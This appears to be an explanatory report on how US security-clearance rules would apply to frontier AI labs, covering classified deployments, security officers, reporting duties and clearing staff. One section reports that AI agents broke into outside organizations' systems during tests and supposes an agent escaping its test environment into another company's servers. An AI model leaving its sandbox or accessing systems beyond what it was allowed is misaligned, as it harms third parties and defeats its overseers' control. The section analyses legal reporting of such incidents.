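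Impact Level 6 networks handle Secret data, but accounts of Level 7 differ. Breaking Defense (2026) calls Level 7 a semi-official term. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* describes the Level 6 and 7 networks as "secret and top-secret," while Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, says both levels cover data classified no higher than Secret.

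The announcement shows that the government wants these companies' products on its classified networks, but it does not mention facility clearances. Breaking Defense describes the companies' AIs, not the companies, as approved for the networks. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies had contracts while others were still finalizing the details, so those others might not have had a classified contract on the day of the announcement.

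The agreement with SpaceX also raises the question of whether a parent company's clearance covers its subsidiary. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, notes that SpaceX "now includes xAI," the developer of the Grok models. Bloomberg had already reported in February that xAI had a deal to run Grok on the Pentagon's classified cloud. If SpaceX holds a clearance for its other government work, that clearance would not automatically extend to xAI as a separate subsidiary, because DCSA processes parents and subsidiaries separately.

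The evidence about Google also concerns the use of its models. Republic World reported that, according to a source who spoke to Reuters, Google had signed a deal allowing the department to use its models for classified work. That supports the government's announcement but doesn't show whether Google's staff would see classified information.

Reflection, a start-up that makes open-source AI and raised $2 billion in October 2025, is an example of how quickly a new company can reach this market. According to Republic World, newer AI companies said the military now takes less than three months to add them to its secret and top-secret systems, down from 18 months or more. Republic World does not make clear whether that time includes a facility clearance. An applicant's paperwork alone can take 45 days, so the three-month figure may refer mainly to approving the product.

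Meta is not one of the eight. It announced in November 2024 that it would make its Llama models available to US agencies working on defense and to their contractors. Because anyone who accepts the license can download Llama's weights, an agency or contractor can run the model on a classified system without Meta's involvement. Classified use of Llama would therefore be weak evidence that Meta has a clearance.

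### When the lab's own staff see classified data

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a contract is "classified" if a company and its employees need access to classified information to perform it, even if the contract document itself is unclassified. Both the lab that signs such a contract and the employees who see the information need clearances at the level of the work.

This arrangement gives the lab its best chance of learning how the government uses its model. OpenAI's agreement may be an example. The company says it will run its own safety software on the department's deployment, including classifiers (programs that detect particular kinds of use). It says this will let it "independently verify" that the department respects its limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The model will run only in the cloud, where OpenAI can update the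 classifiers.

OpenAI does not say what its cleared staff will see. If they can read the prompts that a classifier flags, they could investigate a possible breach, but they could discuss classified details only with cleared colleagues who need to know them. If they receive only totals, they might be able to share them more widely but would not know what the users were doing. Even a total could be classified if it revealed something about an operation.

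The difference matters because OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms. The company's executives would need to know what had happened before deciding. Those without the right clearances would have to rely on an unclassified summary or the judgment of colleagues who could not show them the evidence.

The need-to-know rule also limits what the lab sees under a direct contract. An engineer who keeps the model running might never learn what an analyst uses it for.

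### When another company runs the model

A lab can avoid needing a clearance by supplying its model to a cloud or integration company that already has one. That company holds the classified contract, clears its own staff and runs the model on an authorized system, while the lab provides software and unclassified technical help. Under the rule's definitions, an agreement with a contractor counts as a subcontract only if it requires access to classified information, so a license to run a model would not by itself bring the lab into the program.

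Claude, Anthropic's model, reached classified networks through Palantir, a data-analysis company with many defense and intelligence customers. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that US agencies could use Claude on Palantir's platform. Palantir hosted the model in an environment approved for Secret data. Palantir needed clearances and an authorized system to do this, but hosting Claude there did not by itself require Anthropic to have a clearance.

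Claude may have been running on a classified network before Anthropic was cleared. According to Chambers' account, which gives no date, Anthropic received its Top Secret clearance after starting Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security customers. If the clearance came after the Palantir deal, Claude's history shows that a model can run on a classified network before its developer is cleared.

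Under this arrangement, the lab learns only what the operator or the agency passes on in unclassified form. Anthropic wrote in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that Claude was "reportedly" the only frontier model on the department's classified systems, and used the same word about Claude's role in the department's most important missions. Anthropic either did not know these things for certain or could not confirm them in a public court filing. The company had its own clearance by then, so even a cleared lab may be unable to say publicly how the military uses its model.

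The lab can still limit use through its license or usage policy, but it depends on others to report breaches. OpenAI has criticized other labs for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. If the operator trained the model further on classified data, the lab's uncleared researchers probably could not examine the result.

OpenAI has partnerships with three companies that could act as the operator. *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced one with Leidos in January 2026, one with Accenture Federal Services in May and one with Booz Allen Hamilton in June. Booz Allen's engineers get training and information about OpenAI's planned products, and the two companies describe a "feedback loop" between the model's developers and the people who use it. In classified work, any feedback to uncleared developers would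 have to be unclassified. They might learn that a model had trouble with long documents, for example, but could not see the documents.

A lab can use more than one arrangement at once. Suppose the example lab has 20 cleared engineers testing its model for one agency while a cloud company runs the same model for another agency. The engineers' clearances would not entitle them to know what the second agency was doing with the model, because their task would not require them to know that.

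### When engineers work at government sites

If a lab's engineers do classified contract work at a government site or in another contractor's secure rooms, the engineers and the lab both still need clearances. According to a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, the lab can hold a "non-possessing" facility clearance, which is for companies that keep no classified material at their own offices.

On September 3, 2026, the Department of Defense announced the Secure Space Network, a plan for about 50 mobile secure rooms across the country. The rooms could save a lab the expense of building its own, but it is not yet clear whether companies will have to pay to use them. The plan does not remove the need for a facility clearance.

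Engineers at a government site can watch people use the model and help when it fails. They can take unclassified lessons back to the lab, but not the classified examples behind them. OpenAI's "forward-deployed" engineers may work this way, though the company has not said where they will be.

Government testing of dangerous capabilities could also take this form. Anthropic's advertisement for a facility security officer linked the post to its testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with government agencies. In such a test, the questions and correct answers might be classified even though the model is not. A cleared engineer could then know exactly which answer was dangerous, while the uncleared colleagues who had to fix the model might know only the general area where it failed.

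### When an agency gives individuals access

When an agency gives a lab's employee classified access under its own authority, outside the National Industrial Security Program, only the employee needs the agency's approval. The lab does not need a sponsor or a facility security officer.

An agency might use this power to get advice from a researcher at an AI lab on what advanced models can do. The researcher could learn how the agency uses AI, perhaps including the lab's own model, but could not share any classified details with the lab's managers.

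Approving a lab's engineers one at a time is a poor substitute for a facility clearance when the lab has a contract to perform, because the agency would still be giving them classified information for the company's work. It better suits advice that a person gives the government as an individual.

A lab could truthfully say it has "cleared staff" even if the company itself has no clearance, because individual employees can be granted access to classified information.

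### When the lab receives classified threat information

The Department of Homeland Security's critical infrastructure program may let a lab without a facility clearance receive classified warnings. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides which individuals and organizations may take part. The government treats information technology as a critical infrastructure sector, so a frontier lab could plausibly qualify, but the rule's definition of the program does not mention AI developers.

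The people who receive the information need authorization under the program, and the lab needs Homeland Security's approval to take part as an organization. That approval is not a facility clearance, so the lab could not use it to begin classified work for the Department of Defense.

The information would concern threats to the lab, such as a foreign intelligence service's plan to break into its network. It would not cover how agencies use the lab's model. A warning could be difficult to act on, because the engineers who maintain the threatened system might not be authorized to read it. They would need an unclassified version detailed enough to show them what to fix.

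## What does the security officer do, and what must be reported to the government?

The facility security officer directs how the company protects classified information and handles most of its reports to the government. A cleared company must report possible spying to the FBI. It must tell DCSA about problems with cleared employees, changes in who owns or runs the company, and any loss of classified information. Companies with classified defense contracts have further duties after a cyber incident.

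These duties concern people, ownership and classified information, and none covers dangerous behavior by an AI model as such. A lab would have to report such behavior only if it also involved something the rule covers, such as classified information or possible sabotage, or if a contract required it.

### The four officials

Every cleared company needs a senior management official, a facility security officer and an insider threat official. A company that processes classified information on a computer system at its own site also needs an information system security manager. Section 117.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out their duties, and section 117.12 covers training.

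| Official | Main decisions | Training for the post |
|---|---|---|
| Senior management official | Whom to appoint to the next two posts; how the company responds to classified threat reports | No specific course in the rule |
| Facility security officer | Which measures the company needs to protect classified information | Courses that DCSA considers appropriate, within six months of appointment |
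| Insider threat official | How the company gathers and reports signs that an employee may harm security | One-time specialized training |
| Information system security manager | How the company secures its classified computer systems | No specific course, but enough training and skill for the system's complexity |

The senior management official is the employee with ultimate authority over the company's operations. At the example lab, this is the chief executive, who must stay fully informed about the classified work and cannot delegate accountability for it. This applies even if the lab's engineers see classified information only at government sites.

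The facility security officer runs the company's security program day to day. DCSA gives the officer an initial security briefing, and the company must then brief its other cleared employees before they see classified information and every 12 months afterward. If DCSA approves the company to store classified material, it can require the officer to take a program management course within six months of the approval.

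The insider threat official needs enough authority to manage the insider threat program, according to DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter ISL 2026-01* (2026). The official's training covers counterintelligence, threat response, the law on keeping and using records, and employees' privacy and civil liberties. A company can use DCSA's courses or develop its own. A corporate group can use one official for all its cleared companies if each company appoints that person separately and the official gives DCSA a plan for the whole group.

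The information system security manager needs a clearance at the level of the most sensitive information on the company's systems. The manager briefs users before they get access and certifies to DCSA that each system's security plan is in place and working. The example lab would not need this manager while its 20 engineers worked only at a government site.

How many of the first three posts one person can hold depends on the size and complexity of the company's security operations. A small company might give all three to one person, but the chief executive of a 3,000-person lab would probably have little time to be its security officer too. Combining the security officer and insider threat posts is more practical. If a company separates those two, the security officer must still be an integral member of the insider threat program. The provision on combining posts does not mention the information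 system security manager, so a company that wants to combine that job with another should ask DCSA first.

### The annual self-inspection

A cleared company must formally inspect its own security program at least once a year. The inspection covers the company's classified work, classified computer systems and insider threat program. If employees mark new documents as classified, the inspectors also check a sample of those decisions. The company writes a report on the problems it found and how it resolved them, and keeps the report until DCSA completes its next review.

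The senior management official must then certify to DCSA in writing that the inspection took place, that the other key managers know the results, that the company has taken corrective action, and that management fully supports the program. The chief executive therefore signs this certification every year, even if the security officer did all the work.

The example lab's key managers include the two foreign directors, whom the board has excluded from classified information. The rule does not exempt them from the briefing on the results, so the lab would presumably give them an unclassified version.

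A self-inspection would check whether the lab's engineers had protected the results of a classified model test, not whether the test was good or the model was safe to release.

### Where the security officer's authority ends

The facility security officer directs the measures the company needs to carry out the rule. The officer cannot waive its requirements, because only DCSA can approve an exception. The government also makes the decisions on clearances and classification. The officer can report a cleared engineer to DCSA but cannot revoke the engineer's clearance. If DCSA suspends the clearance, the company must immediately stop the engineer's access to classified information.

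A chief information security officer usually has the wider job of protecting all of a company's computer systems and data, including the model weights at a frontier lab. The rule does not require a company to have one. The information system security manager does similar work, but the rule makes that manager responsible only for systems that process classified information. If a thief copied the weights of an unclassified model from the lab's ordinary servers, the chief information security officer would lead the response, and the facility security officer would have to work out whether the lab must report the theft to the government.

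A lab's head of safety is concerned with whether a model could cause harm, but the rule gives that person no right to see classified test results without a personnel clearance and a need to know. The rule also gives the facility security officer no authority to delay a dangerous model's release. If a classified test revealed a dangerous capability, the security officer could advise on who was allowed to learn about it, but someone else would have to decide what to do about the model.

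### What the company must report

Section 117.8 contains most of the reporting duties. Jones (2026), in *NISPOM in 2026*, writes that most inspection findings arise under this section, though she gives no figures. The main duties are:

| What happened | Who receives the report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversive activity | Nearest FBI field office, with a copy to DCSA | Promptly |
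| Adverse information about a cleared employee | DCSA | No fixed number of days in the rule |
| A suspicious contact with a cleared employee, or an attempt to get unauthorized access to a cleared facility | DCSA | No fixed number of days in the rule |
| A change in ownership, key managers or foreign influence | DCSA | Some negotiations are reportable before there is a deal |
| Loss or suspected compromise of classified information | DCSA | Promptly, once an initial inquiry confirms it |
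| A cyber incident on a defense contractor's approved classified system | DCSA | Immediately |
| A cyber incident on a defense contractor's unclassified system | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

A cleared company must report even "possible" espionage or sabotage to the FBI. The rule covers all of the company's locations and is not limited to classified information. On a plain reading, a cleared lab that suspected a foreign intelligence service of trying to steal an unclassified model's weights would have to tell the FBI, even if the attempt took place at an office that did no classified work. The lab could report by phone first, but it would have to follow up in writing regardless of what the FBI decided to do.

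Adverse information is information that reflects badly on a cleared employee's integrity or character, or suggests that the employee may be unable or unwilling to protect classified information. According to DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter ISL 2021-02* (2021), companies should judge it against the 13 guidelines the government uses to decide whether to grant a clearance. They cannot report rumor or innuendo. If a company dismisses the employee, it must still report what it knows.

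The duty to report adverse information covers employees who have a personnel clearance or are waiting for a decision on one. The example lab would have to report such information about its 20 engineers and its cleared officials, but not about the rest of its 3,000 employees.

The company must also tell DCSA when a cleared employee leaves, changes citizenship or refuses to sign the nondisclosure agreement. If an employee no longer wants access to classified information, the company must report that and the reason. If an engineer at the example lab gave up a clearance because of objections to military AI, the lab would have to report those objections to the government.

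Employees might sue over reports that damage their reputation. The rule cites *Becker v. Philco*, a 1967 federal appeals court decision, and later cases. Under these cases, a company "may not be liable for defamation" for communications the rule or a contract requires it to make to a federal agency.

The wording covers a required report to DCSA, but not the same accusation repeated to a journalist or the employee's next employer. It also refers only to defamation, so an employee might still be able to sue on other grounds. A company that reported a rumor could have trouble arguing that the rule required the report, because the rule forbids reports based on rumor.

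When a company learns of a security violation involving classified information, it must begin an inquiry immediately. If the inquiry confirms a loss or a suspected compromise, the company sends DCSA an initial report and later a final one. In the final report, the company names the person mainly responsible, if there is one, and describes any disciplinary action. It must also state whether the person acted deliberately or negligently, or has recently shown a pattern of carelessness.

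That could be an adjustment for a lab, because many software companies review technical failures without blaming individuals so that engineers will admit their mistakes. A cleared lab could keep doing this for ordinary outages, but its reports to DCSA would have to identify the person at fault. It would also need a graduated scale of penalties for security violations.

Companies that work together on a classified contract must report on each other. If the example lab worked under a larger defense contractor and learned that the contractor might be unable to protect classified information, the lab would have to tell DCSA. The contractor would have to do the same if it learned this about the lab.

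The cyber duties in section 117.8 apply only to companies that have a facility clearance and classified contracts with the Department of Defense. After an incident on an approved classified system, the company must describe the method used, provide a sample of any malicious software it has isolated, and summarize the defense information that may be at risk. Department personnel can ask for access to the company's equipment to investigate, but the company has to give them only enough access to determine whether someone took the department's information and, if so, what was taken.

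For unclassified systems, the company reports incidents as its contracts require. Skadden's *Big Changes Coming for Government Contractors* (2026) describes a proposal that would require contractors to notify the government within 72 hours of a cybersecurity incident involving controlled unclassified information. The proposal would not cover an incident that affected only a lab's own research data.

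### What cleared employees must report themselves

Cleared employees have personal reporting duties under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2016), which applies to nearly everyone with access to classified information. The rule extends these duties to employees still waiting for a clearance decision. DCSA began checking companies' compliance on March 1, 2022.

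Employees report to the facility security officer or someone the company has assigned, who enters the information in a government database. The company must have a written procedure for this. An employee who fails to report can lose eligibility for classified information.

Foreign travel is likely to cause the most paperwork for AI researchers. DCSA treats a trip as official only if it directly supports a US government contract. A cleared engineer who attended a research conference in Vienna or visited one of the lab's foreign offices for commercial work would be on "unofficial" travel, even if the lab paid for the trip.

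The directive requires approval before unofficial travel, but for companies that DCSA oversees, the process is mainly notification. The engineer submits a full itinerary to the company, which reports the trip to the government and provides official travel advice. If the destination appears in the US intelligence community's worldwide threat assessment, the company also coordinates a briefing with a DCSA counterintelligence agent. Once these steps are complete, the Department of Defense considers the trip approved.

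The directive allows some reports after the trip. An engineer has five business days after returning to report a change to the itinerary or an unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico. In an emergency, the engineer should tell the company before leaving and file the full report within five business days of returning.

Reporting foreign contacts is more complicated at a lab where a third of the staff are not US citizens. Under the directive, most US permanent residents are foreign nationals. A cleared employee must report a continuing relationship with a foreign national if it involves affection, personal obligation or intimate contact. The employee must also report some exchanges of personal information, but DCSA limits these to cases where the employee knows the other person's name and nationality, shares information that is not normally public, and has repeated contact or expects to.

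A cleared engineer at the example lab would probably not have to report ordinary work with foreign colleagues. DCSA exempts contact that occurs solely as part of an employee's official duties, unless the company considers it a security concern. A close friendship with one of those colleagues would be reportable. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Industry Reporting Desktop Aid*, a two-page table for companies, marks official foreign contacts as reportable without mentioning the exemption. The letter explains the rule more fully, so the lab could reasonably follow it and ask DCSA about difficult cases.

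At the Secret level, employees must also report arrests, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, treatment for alcohol or drug problems, and use of a foreign passport. They must report contact with a journalist who seeks classified information or other information that the law prohibits them from disclosing.

People with Top Secret clearances must also report foreign bank accounts, foreign property, marriage and several other matters, including any unusual financial gain of $10,000 or more, such as an inheritance. The ODNI directive does not mention the sale of shares in one's employer. Staff at a successful AI lab could make far more than $10,000 from such a sale, so an engineer with a Top Secret clearance should ask the security officer whether to report it.

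Employees must also report certain conduct by other cleared people, such as unexplained wealth, alcohol abuse, criminal conduct and an unwillingness to follow security rules. They must report an apparent mental health problem if they have reason to believe it could affect the person's ability to protect classified information.

### A foreign recruiter approaches an engineer

Suppose a recruiter for a foreign AI company messages one of the example lab's cleared engineers. If the recruiter only describes a job and the engineer ignores the message, the engineer probably has nothing to report. The directive does not require reports of limited or casual contact with foreign nationals, and it does not list job offers as a separate category.

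The contact becomes reportable if the engineer and the recruiter exchange private information over several calls and the engineer knows the recruiter's name and nationality. If the recruiter asks about the lab's classified tests, the engineer must report this as an attempt to obtain classified information, whatever the recruiter's nationality. The report should include the recruiter's name and electronic address, the date and method of contact, and the information the recruiter wanted.

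It is less clear whether questions about the lab's unclassified training methods must be reported. The directive covers attempts to obtain classified information or "other information specifically prohibited by law from disclosure," which might not include an ordinary trade secret. The lab's own duty is wider, because the Code of Federal Regulations requires a cleared company to report efforts to "elicit information" from a cleared employee and does not say that the information must be classified. Read literally, this could include a recruiter pressing the engineer for details of an unclassified model. The lab would be sensible to ask cleared staff to mention such approaches even when the directive doesn't require them to.

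If the recruiter seems to be working for a foreign intelligence service, the security officer should also contact the lab's DCSA counterintelligence agent directly. The officer would also have to report possible espionage to the FBI in writing.

The recruiter might instead approach one of the lab's uncleared researchers, who could know much more about its most advanced models. The lab would not have to report this as a suspicious contact, because that duty covers only contacts with cleared employees, and the researcher would have no duty to report it under the directive. The lab would still have to tell the FBI if it had information about possible espionage, but it might never hear about the approach unless its own policies required the researcher to report it.

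### The sovereign fund raises its stake

Suppose the sovereign fund owns 6 percent of the example lab and negotiates to buy another 9 percent, with the right to appoint a director. The lab must consider its reporting duties before the sale is complete. If the talks could reasonably lead to effective ownership or control by a foreign interest, the lab must send DCSA the details in writing. A 15 percent stake might not give the fund control, but a veto over major decisions could make that less certain. The lab would be safer telling DCSA early.

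Once the deal closes, the lab must report any material change to the information it has already given DCSA about foreign influence. It must submit an updated Standard Form 328 but need not repeat unchanged answers. Section 117.8 sets no percentage threshold for a material change, but more than doubling the stake and adding a right to appoint a director would almost certainly qualify.

Appointing the new director would also be a change in key management, so the lab would have to report the director's citizenship and whether the director had a clearance or the board had excluded them from classified information. DCSA might then replace the lab's existing board resolution with a security control agreement. Under such an agreement, the chair of the board's security committee must send DCSA a yearly compliance report that covers any breach of the agreement, including accidental ones, and any planned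 changes in the lab's ownership or organization.

The lab would also have to report a loan from the fund if it materially changed the answers on the form.

If the lab had no clearance and was not seeking one, these duties would not apply (Covington, *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements*, 2026). Under the Department of Defense's May 2026 proposal on unclassified contracts, however, an uncleared lab with a large enough defense contract could have to report the fund's new stake to DCSA, unless an exemption applied. Covered contractors would have to update their disclosures "when changes occur," according to the law firm Pillsbury. The department estimated that the proposal would affect about 37,740 contractors (Greenberg Traurig, *DoD Proposes Implementing Rule for FOCI Review Expansion for Unclassified Contracts*, 2026).

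### An AI agent reaches outside computers

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) had broken into outside organizations' systems during tests. Suppose an agent at the example lab leaves its test environment and gets into another company's servers. The lab's test network is unclassified and holds no government information.

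The rule probably does not require the lab to report this incident, because the lab has not lost classified information and the incident did not affect an approved classified system. For cyber incidents on unclassified systems, the lab's reporting duties depend on its contracts. A contract clause that protects government data would probably not apply to a network that holds none, but the lab's lawyers would need to check the wording.

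The Code of Federal Regulations defines a cyber incident as actions taken through computer networks that have an actual or potentially adverse effect on an information system or its contents. The definition does not require a human attacker or a malicious purpose, so an agent's intrusion could meet it. The lab would avoid having to report the intrusion only because no reporting duty applied to that network.

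The duty to report to the FBI is less certain. If the lab's logs showed that the agent had acted without outside direction, the event would be hard to describe as espionage or sabotage, though section 117.8 does not define either word. But in the first hours, the lab might not know whether a foreign intelligence service or a disloyal employee had manipulated the agent. If the evidence pointed to either, the lab would have information about possible espionage or sabotage and should report it without waiting to be certain.

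The agent could not be an "insider" under the rule, which uses that word only for cleared personnel, and the lab could not file an adverse information report about it. However, the lab might have to report the engineer who ran the test if the engineer had a clearance and deliberately switched off a safety control, because this could raise doubts about the engineer's willingness to follow security rules. If the engineer had made an honest mistake, or had no clearance, the lab would probably have nothing to report.

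A serious intrusion could also affect the lab's eligibility for a clearance. A cleared company needs a record of lawful conduct and must report changes that might affect the validity of its clearance. If prosecutors charged the lab over the intrusion, it would have a strong reason to tell DCSA. That report would come long after the incident and would concern the lab's legal position more than its model's behavior.

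If the agent had instead been running on a classified system that DCSA had approved for defense work, the lab would have to report a cyber incident immediately. It would also have to investigate and report the compromise if the agent had copied classified information to an outside server. The lab would have a clear duty to report only the test on the classified system, even if the same model had behaved the same way in both tests.

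If the lab's engineers discover during a classified test that the model can help someone design a biological weapon, they must protect any classified details of that finding. As long as those details stay within the approved system, the lab has no loss of information to report to DCSA. The contract might require the lab to give the result to the contracting agency, but the rule would not require the lab to retrain the model or postpone its release.

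## Which employees can be cleared, and how would that change hiring?

Only US citizens can hold an ordinary personnel clearance. Citizens born abroad are eligible, although close relatives or property in another country may count against them. An employer cannot request clearances for staff who have no classified task. Contractors' employees wait more than six months on average for a clearance.

A lab with one modest classified contract could hire much as it did before. Requiring every core model researcher to hold a clearance would change hiring far more. At the example lab, whose figures are invented, this requirement could exclude between 43 and 57 percent of those researchers.

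### From request to decision

The employer must first determine that an employee needs classified access to perform a classified contract. Under section 117.10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the employer then checks original proof of citizenship, such as a birth certificate or a current or expired US passport.

The employee completes Standard Form 86, the "Questionnaire for National Security Positions," in the government's online system. The form covers past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, finances, drug use and criminal record. The facility security officer or another designated employee checks that the answers are complete. The company cannot use the answers for anything else or share them internally, so an engineer's manager should never learn about a past bankruptcy from the form, although the colleague who reviews the form will.

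The government investigates employees at one of two tiers, the lower for access to Confidential and Secret information and the higher for access to Top Secret information and sensitive compartmented information. Investigators use automated record checks wherever possible and do not recheck facts from an earlier investigation that are unlikely to have changed, such as a degree. Some agencies also require a polygraph.

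An official called an adjudicator then judges the results under *Security Executive Agent Directive 4*, which the Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reprints. Its 13 guidelines cover:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- personal conduct, sexual behavior and criminal conduct
- finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
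- handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology

The adjudicator considers the whole person, including how serious and recent any misconduct was, the person's age at the time, and how likely it is to happen again. The directive sets no scoring system or pass mark. Eligibility must be "clearly consistent" with national security interests, and any doubt counts against the applicant. One serious problem can be enough for a refusal, but the adjudicator can recommend approval with a warning or with measures to manage a particular risk.

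Once eligible, the employee signs a nondisclosure agreement and can start classified work. Sensitive compartmented information, special access programs and nuclear data each require a further decision by the agency that controls them. At the March meeting of the program's advisory committee, industry members complained that inefficiencies in nominating contractors' staff for compartmented information had gone unresolved for more than a year (NISPPAC, 2026).

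The government keeps checking people after it clears them. Under continuous vetting, automated record searches produce alerts that officials review. This has largely replaced reinvestigation every few years, and DCSA ended requests for periodic reinvestigations in June 2026 (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). Jamison reports that about 948,000 contractor employees are enrolled, while ClearanceJobs gives 984,000 from the same DCSA presentation, so one of them probably transposed two digits.

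An unresolved alert can prevent a cleared employee from moving to a new contract. At the committee's September 2026 meeting, industry representatives asked how long DCSA takes to resolve alerts, and the agency said it was still developing better figures. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform, reported in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* that the number of alerts waiting for further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter.

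### How long it takes

DCSA presented these averages for contractors' employees at the September meeting:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

At both levels, the decision now takes longer than the investigation. DCSA is trying AI on small steps in background checks, with a person reviewing the results (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Faster record checks would not shorten the total time much if the file then waited four months for an adjudicator.

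Earlier figures look better partly because DCSA counted differently. For the first quarter of fiscal 2026, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported averages of 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret, but these covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases. The September averages cover all cases, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the wait has grown. Separately, GAO found that average times for first Top Secret clearances lengthened from fiscal 2022 to 2025.

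The Performance Accountability Council's figures are much lower, at 40 days for the lower tier and 60 for the higher. They cover only the investigation, again for the fastest 90 percent, and they aren't limited to contractors. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) warns that the council's overall averages include many military recruits and differ significantly from contractors' experience. The September figures are therefore a better guide for a lab planning its staffing.

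DCSA can shorten the wait by granting temporary eligibility while the full process continues, if it has no adverse information that calls the person's eligibility into question. Temporary eligibility normally lasts no more than a year. At the Secret level, it does not cover nuclear data, NATO information or communications security information, which concerns the protection of government communications. DCSA can withdraw temporary eligibility if adverse information emerges, and the employee cannot appeal the withdrawal.

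The council estimates that about 80 percent of people in vetting can start work before a final decision. For a lab, this is encouraging but weak evidence, because only about half of agencies supplied data and people allowed to start work may not be allowed to see classified information.

Hiring someone who already has a clearance is usually faster. If the person's earlier investigation was thorough enough for the new job, the new agency must generally accept it without investigating again, unless there is significant adverse information that no adjudicator has considered. Transfers within the Department of Defense take up to two days, according to the council. A lab could therefore hire a cleared engineer from a defense contractor and have that person working on a classified contract within days, while an equally good but uncleared engineer from another AI company could wait half a year.

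### The guidelines that matter most for AI researchers

Foreign influence is likely to be the most common difficulty, because many AI researchers have family or colleagues abroad. Contact with a foreign relative, friend or professional associate can disqualify an applicant if it creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation, pressure or coercion. The adjudicator considers which country the foreign contact lives in, including whether it is known to target US citizens for sensitive information. An applicant with a mother in Beijing may therefore have a harder case than an otherwise identical applicant with a mother in Toronto.

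The directive lists several facts that can reduce the concern:

- The relatives' country, jobs and activities make it unlikely that the applicant will ever have to choose between them and the United States.
- The applicant has such deep and longstanding ties to the United States that they would resolve any conflict in its favor.
- The contact is casual and infrequent.
- The applicant promptly reported foreign contacts as the rules required.

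Suppose an engineer at the example lab grew up in Shanghai, came to the United States for college 15 years ago and became a citizen four years ago. She owns part of her parents' apartment in Shanghai and calls them every week, so she could not describe the calls as infrequent. Her best argument would be her ties to the United States, such as a husband, children, a house and a career. It would help if her parents were retired schoolteachers, but her case would be much harder if her father worked for a state-owned defense company. Even in the more favorable case, she could be refused a clearance, because any remaining doubt would count against her.

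The apartment is a separate issue under the same guideline, which covers "substantial business, financial, or property interests" abroad or in a foreign-owned business. The concern is that someone could use the asset to pressure its owner, so a valuable or unusual holding is worse than a modest, routine one. A small share of a family home might cause little trouble if most of her wealth was in the United States. A researcher who still owned a large stake in a foreign start-up would have more to explain.

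A separate concern is foreign preference, which means the applicant has acted as if they favored another country over the United States. Dual citizenship does not disqualify an applicant by itself, but hiding it can, as can entering the United States on a foreign passport or taking a job with a foreign government. Exercising the rights of foreign citizenship counts less against applicants who did so before becoming US citizens. This suggests that a researcher who once worked at a foreign government laboratory should expect questions about the job but would not necessarily be refused a clearance.

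An applicant can satisfy one of these guidelines and fail the other. In *ISCR Case No. 24-02253* (Foreman, 2026), an administrative judge found nothing disqualifying under foreign preference but ruled that the applicant had not overcome the concerns about foreign influence.

Drug use is the other issue likely to come up often among young technical staff. Any illegal use or misuse of a controlled substance can raise a concern, and the directive uses the federal definition of those substances, so a researcher in California cannot assume that cannabis is acceptable because the state permits it. Past use does not automatically disqualify someone. The adjudicator can give weight to the time that has passed, a record of abstinence, a break with friends who use drugs, and a signed promise to stop, with an acknowledgment that any further use could end the person's eligibility. People who say they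 intend to continue, or who used drugs while cleared, will have a much weaker case.

Lying about past drug use can hurt an applicant's chances more than the use itself. Deliberately leaving facts off the form is a separate ground for denying a clearance, and refusing to answer an investigator's lawful questions will normally end the application. An applicant who promptly corrects a false answer, before being confronted with it, has a better chance of still being cleared.

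A few other provisions could matter at an AI company. Unexplained wealth is a concern, but a researcher who became rich by selling company shares can show a legal source for the money. Releasing an employer's proprietary information counts as unreliable behavior, so an applicant who leaked a previous lab's research plans may have to explain the leak. Mental health counseling cannot by itself count against anyone.

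### What happens after a refusal

If the Department of Defense is not satisfied that it can clear a contractor's employee, it issues a statement of reasons that lists the concerns under each guideline. The employee can answer in writing and have an administrative judge decide the case. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals handles these cases for the department's contractors and for those of about 20 other agencies and organizations, according to a Department of Energy notice, *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter*. An employee who loses can appeal to the office's Appeal Board, which does not take new evidence, so the employee needs to give the judge any evidence that might help.

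In one foreign-influence case, administrative judge Coacher (2022) denied the clearance more than 19 months after the department issued its statement of reasons. Few labs could hold a classified post open for that long. The directive does not require a lab to dismiss someone who loses the case, so the lab could keep the person on unclassified work.

### What an employer cannot do

A lab cannot request clearances in case it needs them later. The rule limits requests to the minimum number of employees and consultants necessary for the company's contracts and its other duties under the program, and it forbids using requests "to establish a cache of cleared employees." If a contract needs 20 engineers, the lab could probably justify a few more to cover illness and turnover, though the rule doesn't specify how many. The lab could not request clearances for 100 engineers in the hope of winning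 a larger contract next year.

A lab can still end up with more cleared people than it currently needs. When an employee's classified task ends, the company ends their access, but the government's eligibility decision can remain in effect. If the employee stays and later needs access again, the company can usually restore it without a new investigation.

The company also cannot request clearances for a subcontractor's staff, but it can for its own consultants, whom the rule treats as employees for security purposes. A professor who advised the lab part-time could be cleared this way, but could see classified material only on the lab's premises or during authorized visits elsewhere.

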